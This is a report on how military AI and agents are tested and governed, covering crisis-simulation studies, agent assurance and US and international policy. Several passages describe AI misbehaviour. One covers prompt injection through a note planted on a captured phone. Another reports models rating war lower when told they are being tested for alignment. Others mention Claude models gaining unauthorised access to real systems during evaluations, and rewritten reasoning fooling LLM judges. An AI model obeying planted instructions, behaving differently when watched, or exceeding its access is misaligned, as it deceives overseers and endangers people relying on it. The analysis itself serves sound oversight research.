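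Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, argues that some false answers from language models are unavoidable. According to Defense One's summary of his argument, a model performs a limited amount of computation per word fragment, so it has to guess when a task needs more computation than the whole answer allows. An agent can partly get round this limit by writing out longer working or passing a calculation to ordinary software. The limit also doesn't explain wrong answers to easy questions, such as the name of a unit.

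Developers can reduce false statements by giving the model documents along with the question and requiring a reference for each claim, which an analyst can open. But if a report is outdated, even an accurate summary of it will be too. Documents also expose the model to prompt injection, in which it treats part of its source material as an instruction. This can happen because a language model receives its instructions and source material as one stream of text. An enemy who expects a phone to be captured could leave a note on it telling any AI system to omit a certain depot from its summary. Richard and colleagues point out that checks on a file's format don't catch this, because the file is valid.

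Test results are also hard to apply to newer models and to real wars. Suppliers replace their leading models every few months, but security approval for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The Pentagon nevertheless wants new models in use within 30 days of release. Because armed forces can't inspect the training data, testers can't tell whether it included their questions. A model trained on a published war game and its analysis may do well in that game but badly in a real war.

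### The same crisis, five times

Military researchers were studying these problems before the current models existed. In a 2024 experiment, five models each ran eight imaginary countries through a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a war. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), every model escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

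Choosing from a list makes answers easy to compare, but staff officers usually ask for advice in free text. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models to advise a president in a crisis over the Taiwan Strait. They collected 20 answers per simulation and compared all 190 pairs:

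$$I = \frac{1}{190}\sum_{i<j}\bigl[1 - B(a_i, a_j)\bigr]$$

Here $B$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how similar two answers are in meaning. To interpret the inconsistency scores, the researchers altered ordinary texts in known ways. Swapping in synonyms gave an inconsistency of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37, so they took 0.25 as the point where the meaning starts to differ. By this standard, all five models gave advice that differed in substance from one run to the next. Even with the temperature set to zero, which should remove the randomness, rewording the question without changing its meaning could cause more inconsistency in most of the models than random sampling had.

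All five of those models are obsolete. The best evidence on newer ones comes from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by CSIS and the company Scale AI. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 questions by changing which country the decision-maker represented and adding sentences about the stakes. Eight models answered each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers.

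In the crisis scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear weapons. The table shows the share of questions on which a model gave the same answer in all five runs, and the share on which it recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others.

| Model | All five answers identical | Nuclear in some runs only |
|---|---|---|
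| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All eight | 43% | 24% |

Even a model that gave its preferred answer 85 percent of the time on every question would give five matching answers only $0.85^5 \approx 44$ percent of the time, close to the overall 43 percent in the study. But at least four of its answers would match on 84 percent of questions, compared with only 67 percent in the study. So the models' answers were nearly fixed on some questions and close to a toss-up on others. A planner who asks once can't tell which kind of question it was. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five on average, a planner will see this recommendation 20 percent of the time with a single query,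 and at least once 67 percent of the time with five.

The five runs differed slightly because the researchers shuffled the order of the options each time. The order had little effect in the crisis scenarios but mattered more in the arms-control scenarios, where Llama chose whichever option came second 65 percent of the time.

A model can be consistent without being cautious. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in the crisis scenarios but also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers. Threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent. The models also recommended a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10 percent). Some of that gap may reflect the countries' real policies, so Jensen and colleagues don't call it bias.

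The study has no human baseline, so it doesn't show that models are less consistent than people. Two groups of officers would also disagree about a nuclear crisis, and nobody has put these questions to officers. The results do show that a tester who runs each scenario only once measures very little. The models tested date from 2025 and early 2026, and suppliers have since replaced most of them.

### One extra sentence

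Testers also need a model to behave in use as it did in the test. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, how willing they would be to start a war, from 0 to 100. The question described five features as low or high: the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times, then repeated this with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start.

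That sentence lowered the average willingness rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and the ratings fell for all 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 26.8 to almost zero. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models, while with it, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12. This happened mainly because the chance of success and public support had less effect. Chupilkin found no clear evidence that civilian deaths had more.

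The models may behave better when they are being watched, or they might have taken the sentence's mention of human values as a request to consider them. Chupilkin acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two explanations and doesn't claim that any model was deceptive. Either explanation is a problem for testers, because a sentence that nobody would include in a real briefing changed both the answer and the reasons for it. Testers can at least run each scenario with and without any mention of a test and report both results.

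Time limits can also affect how a model performs. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated nuclear crises and found that Claude Sonnet 4 was patient and effective without a deadline but vulnerable to nuclear gambles with one, a weakness that a test without deadlines would have missed.

### Eight assumptions behind military testing

These experiments mostly used single questions. An agent works through many steps, each of which affects the next, and may pass work to other agents. If each of 50 steps has a 99 percent chance of being right and the agent never corrects itself, the chance that the whole task is right is about 61 percent. Real agents correct some mistakes, but they can also build on the ones they miss.

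Richard and colleagues asked in August 2026 whether existing military test methods work for AI agents. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They identified eight assumptions, in four groups, that these practices rely on about the system under test, and concluded that agents weaken all of them.

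| Group | Assumption | Why agents weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can describe the possible behaviour and sample it | The agent devises new actions while pursuing a goal |
| | Testers know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| | The set of connected systems is fixed | Users can add tools and further agents after approval |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent and come from a stable process | Each step feeds the next, and memory carries over between runs |
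| | Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Memory can change behaviour while the version number stays the same |
| | The objective is fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Composability | A part behaves in the whole system as it did alone | One agent's free text becomes another agent's input |
| Supervisability | A person has the understanding, authority and time to step in | The agent acts fast, and its behaviour shifts over time |

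Most methods of efficient testing rely on the first assumption. Testers divide cases into similar groups and try a few from each. Suppose an agent proposes moving two units. One is a maintenance company changing depots. The other is the force protecting the main attack, which would leave an hour before the attack begins. Both proposals are "reassign a unit", so a tester who samples only the maintenance company's move may conclude that such proposals are safe.

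The assumption about objectives fails less visibly. If an agent moves a bridge from fifth to first on a list of priorities, a reader cannot tell from the list whether the agent responded correctly to new intelligence or misread what the commander wanted.

Some of these weaknesses aren't new. An ordinary detector's test results also go out of date when winter comes, even though its software hasn't changed. But an agent with a memory also changes through use, which a detector usually doesn't. For the composability problem, Richard and colleagues cite some direct evidence from a 2024 experiment in which attackers tried to get harmful output from two models. The attackers succeeded less than 3 percent of the time with either model alone, but 43 percent of the time when they split the work between the two. The experiment tested a deliberate attack rather than ordinary headquarters work, but it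 shows that two parts can each pass a safety test that the combination fails.

### The picture the next watch inherits

One of Richard and colleagues' scenarios concerns an agent that maintains the shared map of ships, aircraft and submarines around a naval task group. Officers keep watch in shifts, and the agent's memory lets each new officer start with an up-to-date picture. An invented night shows what can go wrong:

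1. At 02:10, radar picks up a ship. A fishing boat was in the same area the evening before, so the agent labels the contact "fishing vessel" and stores the label.
2. At 03:00, the agent looks for gaps in the map. The contact already has a label, so the agent sends the patrol aircraft to look at something else.
3. At 04:00, the watch changes. The officer going off duty knew that the label was a guess. The new officer sees the same words and symbol as for ships that somebody has actually identified.
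4. At 05:30, a second agent uses the map to write the commander's morning summary, which reports no hostile ships within 40 kilometres.
5. At 06:00, the "fishing vessel" turns towards the task group at 30 knots.

Human officers also lose caveats when they hand over a watch, but the new officer can ask the old one how sure they were. Here the agent both identifies the gaps in the map and chooses how to fill them, so the guess also prevented the check that might have corrected it.

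The software version is the same at 06:00 as when the agent passed its tests, so under current practice nothing triggers a new test. Wiping the memory at every change of watch would restore the tested state but remove the feature the navy wanted. The agent's use of sensors is also hard to test. If testers switch off the patrol aircraft to see how much it matters, the agent will use other sources instead, and the testers can't easily tell whether the loss of the aircraft or the switch to other sources affected the result.

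Testers could measure the effect of the memory by changing only the memory between runs. They might replay the radar data from 05:30 onwards 60 times with the 02:10 guess in memory and 60 times without it. If the agent warned of the approaching ship in time in 41 runs with the guess and 58 without it, the guess would have caused most of the missed warnings. Testers can do this for a system in service only if its software records where each item in memory came from and whether it is an observation or an inference. Richard and colleagues found that few deployed systems seem to keep such records.

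A correction also has to reach everything that depended on the mistake. If the patrol aircraft identifies a warship at 05:45, changing the map isn't enough, because the commander already has the morning summary and other agents may have it in memory.

### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record can't support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command and control". An assurance case could still support narrower ones. They propose ten, covering the first three groups of assumptions:

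| Claim | Possible evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a limited role in stated conditions | Scenarios sampled from those conditions, as for self-driving cars | A war is harder to describe in advance than a road |
| Reviewers can recognise a bad plan behind a good-looking answer | Step-by-step review of the agent's log | Costly, and often no agreed right answer |
| Software checks high-consequence actions against rules first | A rule checker between the model and its tools | A commander's intent is hard to write as a rule |
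| Testers can tell real change from run-to-run variation | Many runs from the same starting memory | A good average can hide severe local instability |
| They can trace a change to its cause and judge whether it was warranted | Logs, replays and altered memories | Few records of where memories came from |
| Corrections reach everything that depends on them in time | Tests that follow copies and summaries | Damage may spread before every copy is corrected |
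| Evidence about the parts is re-established for the whole | The same scenarios with the agents arranged differently | The number of arrangements grows quickly |
| Testers can observe the messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages | Free text has no specification to test against |
| They can trace a failure to its origin | Known errors planted at different points | A well-formed falsehood passes most checks |
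| They can detect new behaviour by the group | Monitoring of coordination and tool use | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

The claim about rules comes closest to the runtime protection used in aircraft. Software can require a valid approval code, as it can for a drone's weapon release, but it can't determine whether the officer who issued the code had good information. Such barriers also need testing. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed failures in their evaluation programmes. In Anthropic's case, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

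Reading every step of an agent's log is slow, so developers increasingly have another language model do it. Richard and colleagues cite work in which researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions unchanged, and found that this could raise the judging model's rate of false approvals by up to 90 percent. An enemy who can influence the agent's text might therefore influence the judging model's verdict. Richard and colleagues recommend using such models to sort cases, not for certification.

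Comparing whole groups of agents can take many test runs, because results vary from run to run. In a review that Richard and colleagues cite, seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than this variation. Suppose one arrangement of agents succeeds in 70 percent of missions and another in 74 percent. With 20 runs of each, chance alone would often produce a difference several times as large as this four-point gap. Telling the two apart reliably would take about 2,000 runs of each.

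The paper has important limits, most of which Richard and colleagues acknowledge. They inferred the strain on the eight assumptions by comparing descriptions of agents with descriptions of test methods. They didn't test any agents, so their work shows where existing evidence is likely to fail, but not how often. Secret programmes may have solved some of the problems, and many of the proposed methods come from preprints and are untried in military settings. Richard and colleagues found their interviewees through personal contacts. They also left out the claims needed for supervisability, because their set of practices didn't include experiments on human users. That is a large omission, since the Pentagon's promise about Agent Network depends on a commander being in charge of every decision.

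They suggest assigning an owner and an expiry date to each doubt that testing can't resolve. A navy might approve the map agent for 90 days, name an officer responsible for the risk from inherited guesses, and withdraw the approval automatically if nobody has produced new evidence by then.

### The argument over weapons

In February 2026, Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person. He wrote that leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for this and that the necessary safeguards don't exist. He didn't reject such weapons in principle, and said they may prove critical to national defence. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but it hadn't accepted. (His other condition, a ban on mass surveillance of Americans, was mainly about democratic values.)

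The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" of Anthropic's technology and threatened to cut the company off. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the Pentagon's new contract language made "virtually no progress" on either point. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. According to Kane and Chaudhry, a presidential memorandum signed in June requires the government to end contracts with companies that limit what the Pentagon can do with their technology.

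So the two sides were partly answering different questions, Amodei about what the technology can do and the Pentagon about who sets the limits. An army has good reason to worry about a supplier that could restrict a model during a war. But the law doesn't settle whether a model works, and somebody has to be able to find out. Kane and Chaudhry see a problem in leaving such policy to private companies, but argue that the government's claim to be the sole judge is weak as long as it can't properly test what it buys.

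Mary Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, would go further than Anthropic. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), she proposes that governments forbid the use of generative AI to "control, direct, guide or govern any weapon", on board or remotely, until researchers can model and predict the AI's false statements. Her ban would apply even with a person in the loop. It is less clear whether it would cover a model that only ranks targets, since ranking may not count as directing a weapon.

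The condition for lifting the ban is demanding. Testers can estimate how often a model gives false answers to a kind of question, but predicting which answer will be false is much harder, and nobody can do it reliably for human analysts either. For a weapon that attacks without a person involved, though, it is reasonable to require more than a good average accuracy, because nobody is there to catch a false answer. In another paper, *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons Systems*, Cummings calls for physical test ranges and shared evaluation standards for weapons AI in general, and warns against relying on simulation alone.

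Supporters of these tools compare them with the staff officers who would otherwise do the work, who also misread reports and forget caveats when exhausted in wartime. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that AI helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company, told Defense One that he had seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, though he also warned of confident agents with no logbook and no responsible human. The gain in speed is plausible and probably large, but there is no comparable public evidence that decisions improve.

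Whether a checked model does better than tired people depends on the check. Let $m$ be the share of the model's target summaries with a serious error, $c$ the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, and $h$ the share of serious errors when officers write the summaries without a reviewer. The model with a reviewer is better if

$$m(1-c) < h$$

If, hypothetically, the model had an error rate of 10 percent and the officers 6 percent, a reviewer would have to catch at least 40 percent of the model's errors to match the officers' rate. Catching 70 percent would lower the model's rate to 3 percent, but a hurried reviewer who caught only 30 percent would leave it at 7 percent, which is worse than not using the model. The comparison also favors the model, because an army could have a second officer review the human summaries too.

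The planned pace leaves little time for such checks. According to Kane and Chaudhry, officials have set a goal of 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour with Maven. If a cell of 20 people shared that work equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That would have to cover confirming what the target is, weighing the expected civilian harm against its military value, and a lawyer's review of the decision.

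Anthropic's distinction between weapons with and without a person in the loop matters less if that person approves nearly everything. A high approval rate can mean that the recommendations are good or that approving them has become routine, as Richard and colleagues point out. An army could find out which by planting known errors, such as a clinic labelled as a barracks, among the recommendations in exercises run at wartime speed and counting how many its officers reject.

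## What do governments require, and is it carried out?

Government requirements, and whether anybody checks that they are met, largely determine whether an army plants known errors in its exercises or tests a detector on snow before winter. Some rules only state an aim, such as minimising bias. Others require evidence in the form of a test result or a document, and a bad one can stop the system. The public record is fullest for the United States, where GAO reviewed in October 2026 how far the Pentagon had carried out its own policy.

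### US policy from 2020 to 2026

The 2020 principles called for reliable, traceable and equitable AI but set no numerical standards. In May 2021 the deputy defence secretary issued a memo with six "tenets" for applying them, covering governance, soldiers' trust, purchasing, requirements, cooperation with partners and the workforce. A year later the defence department published its *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*. According to GAO, the Pathway divided the work into 64 lines of effort and assigned them to particular offices, which were to develop tools and processes for applying the principles at every stage of a system's life. The department presented this as a way to adopt AI faster, reasoning that people hesitate less to use a system they trust.

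Weapons that choose their own targets have a stricter rule, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, better known as Directive 3000.09. The latest publicly known version dates from January 2023. For a drone that finds and attacks launchers by itself, it works roughly like this:

1. Before formal development starts, three senior officials review the proposal. They consider, among other things, whether commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
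2. Engineers test the drone in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures. It has to keep to the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator.
3. Before the drone enters service, senior officials review it a second time, with the test results.
4. If the software later changes, including through machine learning, the drone has to go through testing again.

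The directive does require substantive evidence, although the deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Its main limit is that it covers only weapons. A detector needs two senior reviews if it steers a drone, but an analyst can use the same detector in Maven without either review, even though its output may lead to the same strike.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, changed the emphasis in January 2026 with a six-page AI strategy for what he now calls the Department of War. It requires the department to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their public release. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement. The strategy lists testing among the possible "blockers", along with security approvals, contracting and hiring rules. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient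 AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

The board can't waive operational testing before a major weapon goes into full production, because federal law requires it. But the 2020 principles, Directive 3000.09 and the test manuals are the department's own policy, not statute, so the board could apparently waive parts of any of them, and the strategy doesn't require it to publish what it waives. The board, which is in charge of removing barriers, belongs to the under secretary for research and engineering. Since August 2025 the under secretary has also supervised CDAO, the Pentagon AI office in charge of Responsible AI.

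The strategy also redefined "Responsible AI", which had meant the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy under the 2020 principles. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth required models to be free of ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and of suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military uses. Neither requirement covers a target detector's errors, so the Air Force's overconfident targeting program would not have violated either one. The strategy doesn't repeal the 2020 principles, but it orders CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy's directives.

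The strategy requires CDAO to track how fast projects deploy, how long operational cycles take, how much people use each system and how it affects the mission. It names no measure of errors or civilian harm. Future funding depends mainly on usage and mission impact, and exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI may have their funding adjusted. Units therefore have a reason to use the software whether or not it helps them.

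The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's memorandum of 5 June, gave assurance more weight, at least on paper, by making it one of four pillars of policy. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Its definition of robustness is more demanding than anything in the 2020 principles, because a system has to maintain "a level of performance" outside its intended operating conditions. A detector approved for the desert would also have to work to some degree in the jungle, but the memorandum doesn't set the level, so a recall of 5 percent might be enough.

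The memorandum also forbids suppliers from materially changing an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule is meant to stop companies from switching off or restricting a tool in wartime, but it should also help investigators by preventing unannounced updates. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include analysing and correcting failures, but no order in the public text uses the term.

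| US text | Brittleness | Bias | Explainability | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 principles | Tests within defined uses | Steps to minimise unintended bias | "Appropriate understanding" among staff | Auditable methods and documentation |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Realistic tests against an adaptive enemy; new tests after changes | Only through the 2020 principles | Controls that trained operators readily understand | Technology and data that staff can audit |
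| January 2026 strategy | Nothing specific | No ideological "tuning"; benchmarks for objectivity | Nothing specific | Data catalogues, meant mainly for access |
| June 2026 memorandum | Robustness, even outside intended conditions | No "ideological bias" | Nothing specific | No material change by a supplier without approval |

Both 2026 texts treat bias as political slant, which is a legitimate concern for a chatbot. Neither addresses whether a detector makes more mistakes about some civilians than others.

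The memorandum's deadlines included 3 September for updating Directive 3000.09 and issuing a new policy for governing AI in national security systems, and 3 October for sending standard testing methods to the White House. A planned AI test range depends on funding from Congress. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued in July that the directive's definitions needed only an update. The wording of those definitions matters outside the Pentagon too, since both sides in the dispute over Claude used the idea of a fully autonomous weapon.

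Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum neither names an office responsible for assurance nor directs funding for it. Their criticism is slightly too harsh on testing, because the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence have to deliver the standard methods. But nobody has to confirm that a given system has passed the tests. The memorandum also cancelled its 2024 predecessor and the associated guidance, which had required risk assessments and realistic tests for high-impact uses of AI. The replacement policy is supposed to resemble the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate", so it could restore many of these requirements or very few.

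### Fewer testers and new test bodies

Rules that require test results depend on people to run the tests and judge them. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone independent of a weapon's developers would report on whether it works. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

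Some duplication is likely in any organisation that checks other people's tests. However, the office still has its legal duties for major programmes, which leaves less capacity for anything the law doesn't specifically require. Many AI tools are updates to existing software rather than major programmes.

Congress moved in the other direction with the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act required the Pentagon to form a team from several of its offices by June 2026 to assess AI models, and to have a common framework for those assessments by June 2027. It also called for a task force on "sandboxes", closed computing environments where staff can try out AI safely. Even if the framework is on time, it will come 17 months after the strategy's 30-day target, and several generations of models will have entered service by then. In August 2026 Kane and Chaudhry wrote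 that the Pentagon had not expanded its evaluation infrastructure, workforce or legal capacity to match its longer list of AI suppliers.

### What GAO found

GAO's review is the best public evidence on whether the Pentagon follows its own AI policy. Its auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The answers below come from EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026):

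| Subject | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies in guidance | 9 had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities in guidance | 7 had taken steps |
| Requirements matching the tenets | 4 said the project had none |
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 didn't know |

The components had done more to create committees than to build the tenets into their engineering requirements. The three "don't know" answers are worrying because monitoring is how a force finds out, for example, that a detector has stopped working in snow. Four projects had no identified risks, which isn't reassuring either, because their teams may not have looked for any.

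Some of the answers have more innocent explanations. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told the radio network NPR that some projects were at an early stage, when nobody may have planned the monitoring yet. GAO also warns that the ten cases can't represent the whole department. Even if the auditors had picked them at random, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be compatible with a true share across the department of anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. CDAO officials thought the department's total of 378 reported AI uses was probably too low.

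GAO ran the survey from June to August 2025, half a year before Hegseth's strategy, so the answers can't show whether the 30-day target or the Barrier Removal Board has made things better or worse.

The department's main forum for these questions, the Responsible AI Working Council, dates from 2021. It didn't meet for much of the survey period, from late 2024 until August 2025, because CDAO staff were busy with other work, such as a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components told GAO they had run into problems during that time that the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight structure and had trouble finding out what others were doing. The council has since met again but still has no charter setting out who does what or how often it should meet, so GAO considers it "at risk of lapsing again".

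CDAO's Responsible AI Division was allowed to employ ten people, including an AI ethicist, but had filled only three of those posts as of February 2026. Officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest while CDAO was reorganising. The division is supposed to help the whole department, and several officials in the survey said that better access to expertise like the division's would help them. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools from the division were unavailable on classified systems, where much of the work on targeting takes place.

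CDAO's records showed 29 of the 64 lines of effort unfinished in April 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares this with the department's schedule, which aimed for 56 percent completion by fiscal year 2024, 76 percent by 2025 and 84 percent by 2026. The department had finished 35 lines, or 55 percent, one short of its 2024 target. To reach the 2026 target, it would have had to finish 19 more in about five months.

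Completing a line of effort doesn't prove that a system is safer, however. CDAO counted completed tasks but didn't measure how well people were putting Responsible AI into practice. An office can complete a line of effort by publishing a guide, whether or not anyone reads it. The count might also understate progress if the unfinished lines were the least useful ones, but the published accounts don't show whether they were.

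The policy's weak legal status partly explains this. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day", Czyz said of the 2021 tenets in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The tenets show what the department wants, but they don't have the force of a formal instruction, so an official who ignores them breaks no rule.

GAO recommended that CDAO give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed with both by email, but had carried out neither by 22 October. Its agreement on staffing seems inconsistent with the officials' expectation that they wouldn't hire anyone. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to implement older recommendations on AI collaboration and staff. One of those, from a GAO review of the defence workforce, was to set a timeline for working out who in the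 department counts as an AI worker. It was still open in September 2025, and the department had said it needed more money to do this.

DoD OIG, the Pentagon's inspector general, found similar delays. It concluded that CDAO was overdue with both its AI policy and the plan for carrying out its 2023 strategy, and that the missing policy had caused confusion about the office's role. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), published in April, examined 13 AI purchases by four agencies, including the Defense Department. None of the agencies systematically collected lessons from them, such as which contract terms on testing and data rights had worked. An Air Force respondent in the October review complained that suppliers' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms. If another buyer had recorded contract terms that solved this problem, they could have been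 shared.

### Rules in other countries

Outside the United States, most texts on military AI state aims. A few ask for evidence:

| Text | Force | What somebody has to show |
|---|---|---|
| JSP 936, the British defence ministry's AI directive | Binding on the ministry's own staff | Risk assessments and evidence about data and tests |
| NATO's six principles | Political commitment by allies | Nothing specific |
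| India's framework for trustworthy military AI | Guidance | Evaluation against five principles |
| EU AI Act | Law, with an exclusion for military use | Nothing for purely military systems |
| Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions | Treaty law | A legal review of each new weapon |
| Declarations from the REAIM summits | Voluntary | Nothing |

JSP 936, published in November 2024, comes closest to a working system of evidence. Its first part uses "must" throughout, and each main defence organisation has to appoint a senior officer responsible for its AI. Teams have to assess ethical risks from the start of a project and keep the assessment up to date, and riskier projects need approval from higher up. But it is an internal rule, so the ministry can change it without a vote in Parliament, and a civilian harmed by a British system couldn't easily rely on it in court.

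NATO adopted six principles for AI in October 2021, including "explainability and traceability", "reliability" and "bias mitigation", which together cover all four problems. A review board began work on a certification standard in February 2023 and planned to finish that year. Allies could then demand evidence that systems follow the principles by refusing to buy any without a certificate. NATO's revised strategy of July 2024 still listed a common landscape for testing and validation as a goal.

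India's armed forces introduced their framework, Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, in October 2024. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. It is meant for evaluators as well as developers, but no published results show how strictly anyone applies it.

China has published less about its military's internal rules, but its specialists openly discuss the same weaknesses. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews 59 Chinese-language journal articles. Many of the writers worried that opaque systems would behave unpredictably, that the army lacked good data, and that its testing was inadequate. The articles aren't official policy, and some writers may exaggerate problems to win funding. Even so, the articles are evidence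 against a common argument for deploying military AI quickly, which is that China will deploy it without any of these doubts.

The EU's AI Act is the strictest general law on AI, and it sets requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight in high-risk systems. It doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion depends on what the system is for rather than who buys it, so a company that sells the same language model to hospitals and armies still has to meet the Act's requirements for the civilian product. An army may therefore get some of the documentation indirectly, but not for a target detector built only for military use, which the Act doesn't cover.

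### Legal review and the UN talks

Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. It binds more than 170 states. The United States is not one of them, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy. A lawyer can't review an AI weapon without technical evidence. To judge whether a drone can distinguish a launcher from a milk tanker, for example, the lawyer needs the drone's error rates in the places where the army intends to use it.

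The article doesn't prescribe a review method, set an acceptable error rate or require states to publish results, and only a minority of states are known to carry out reviews regularly. It is also poorly suited to software that changes. Unlike a rifle, a detector can be retrained after lawyers have reviewed it, and the article doesn't specify how large a change makes a weapon new. Lawyers also disagree about whether decision-support software such as Lavender counts as a means or method of warfare, which it must for the article to require a review.

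The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced voluntary texts since 2023. The "Blueprint for Action" from the 2024 summit in Seoul is unusually direct on explainability and traceability, stating that relevant staff should be able to understand, explain, trace and trust a system's output. About 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States but not China. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and the United States and China did not sign.

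The 128 member states of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. Their review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. Instead, a group of experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide whether it is binding only after it is drafted.

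The main dispute was over wording. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority supported a proposal for a legally binding protocol at the start of the week. By Friday it had become a "framework protocol", a form that nobody could quite explain. At about two on Saturday morning the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed. Løvold favours a treaty, but Jurist's account of the outcome agrees on the essentials.

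Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Most other governments taking part replied that the law wasn't designed for automated targeting decisions. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The result commits all the major military powers to work on a text, but any of them can veto it.

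Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate elsewhere, as they did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three countries would bind few of the armies that are furthest ahead in developing them, though it might still influence what companies build and what allies will do together.

These options would do little to regulate decision-support systems. Maven, Lavender and Agent Network all leave the formal decision to a person, so a treaty limited to weapons that attack without human intervention wouldn't cover them. The binding rules for such software are still the general laws of war, which require feasible precautions but don't specify what evidence about a model's errors a commander needs.

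### Speed against assurance

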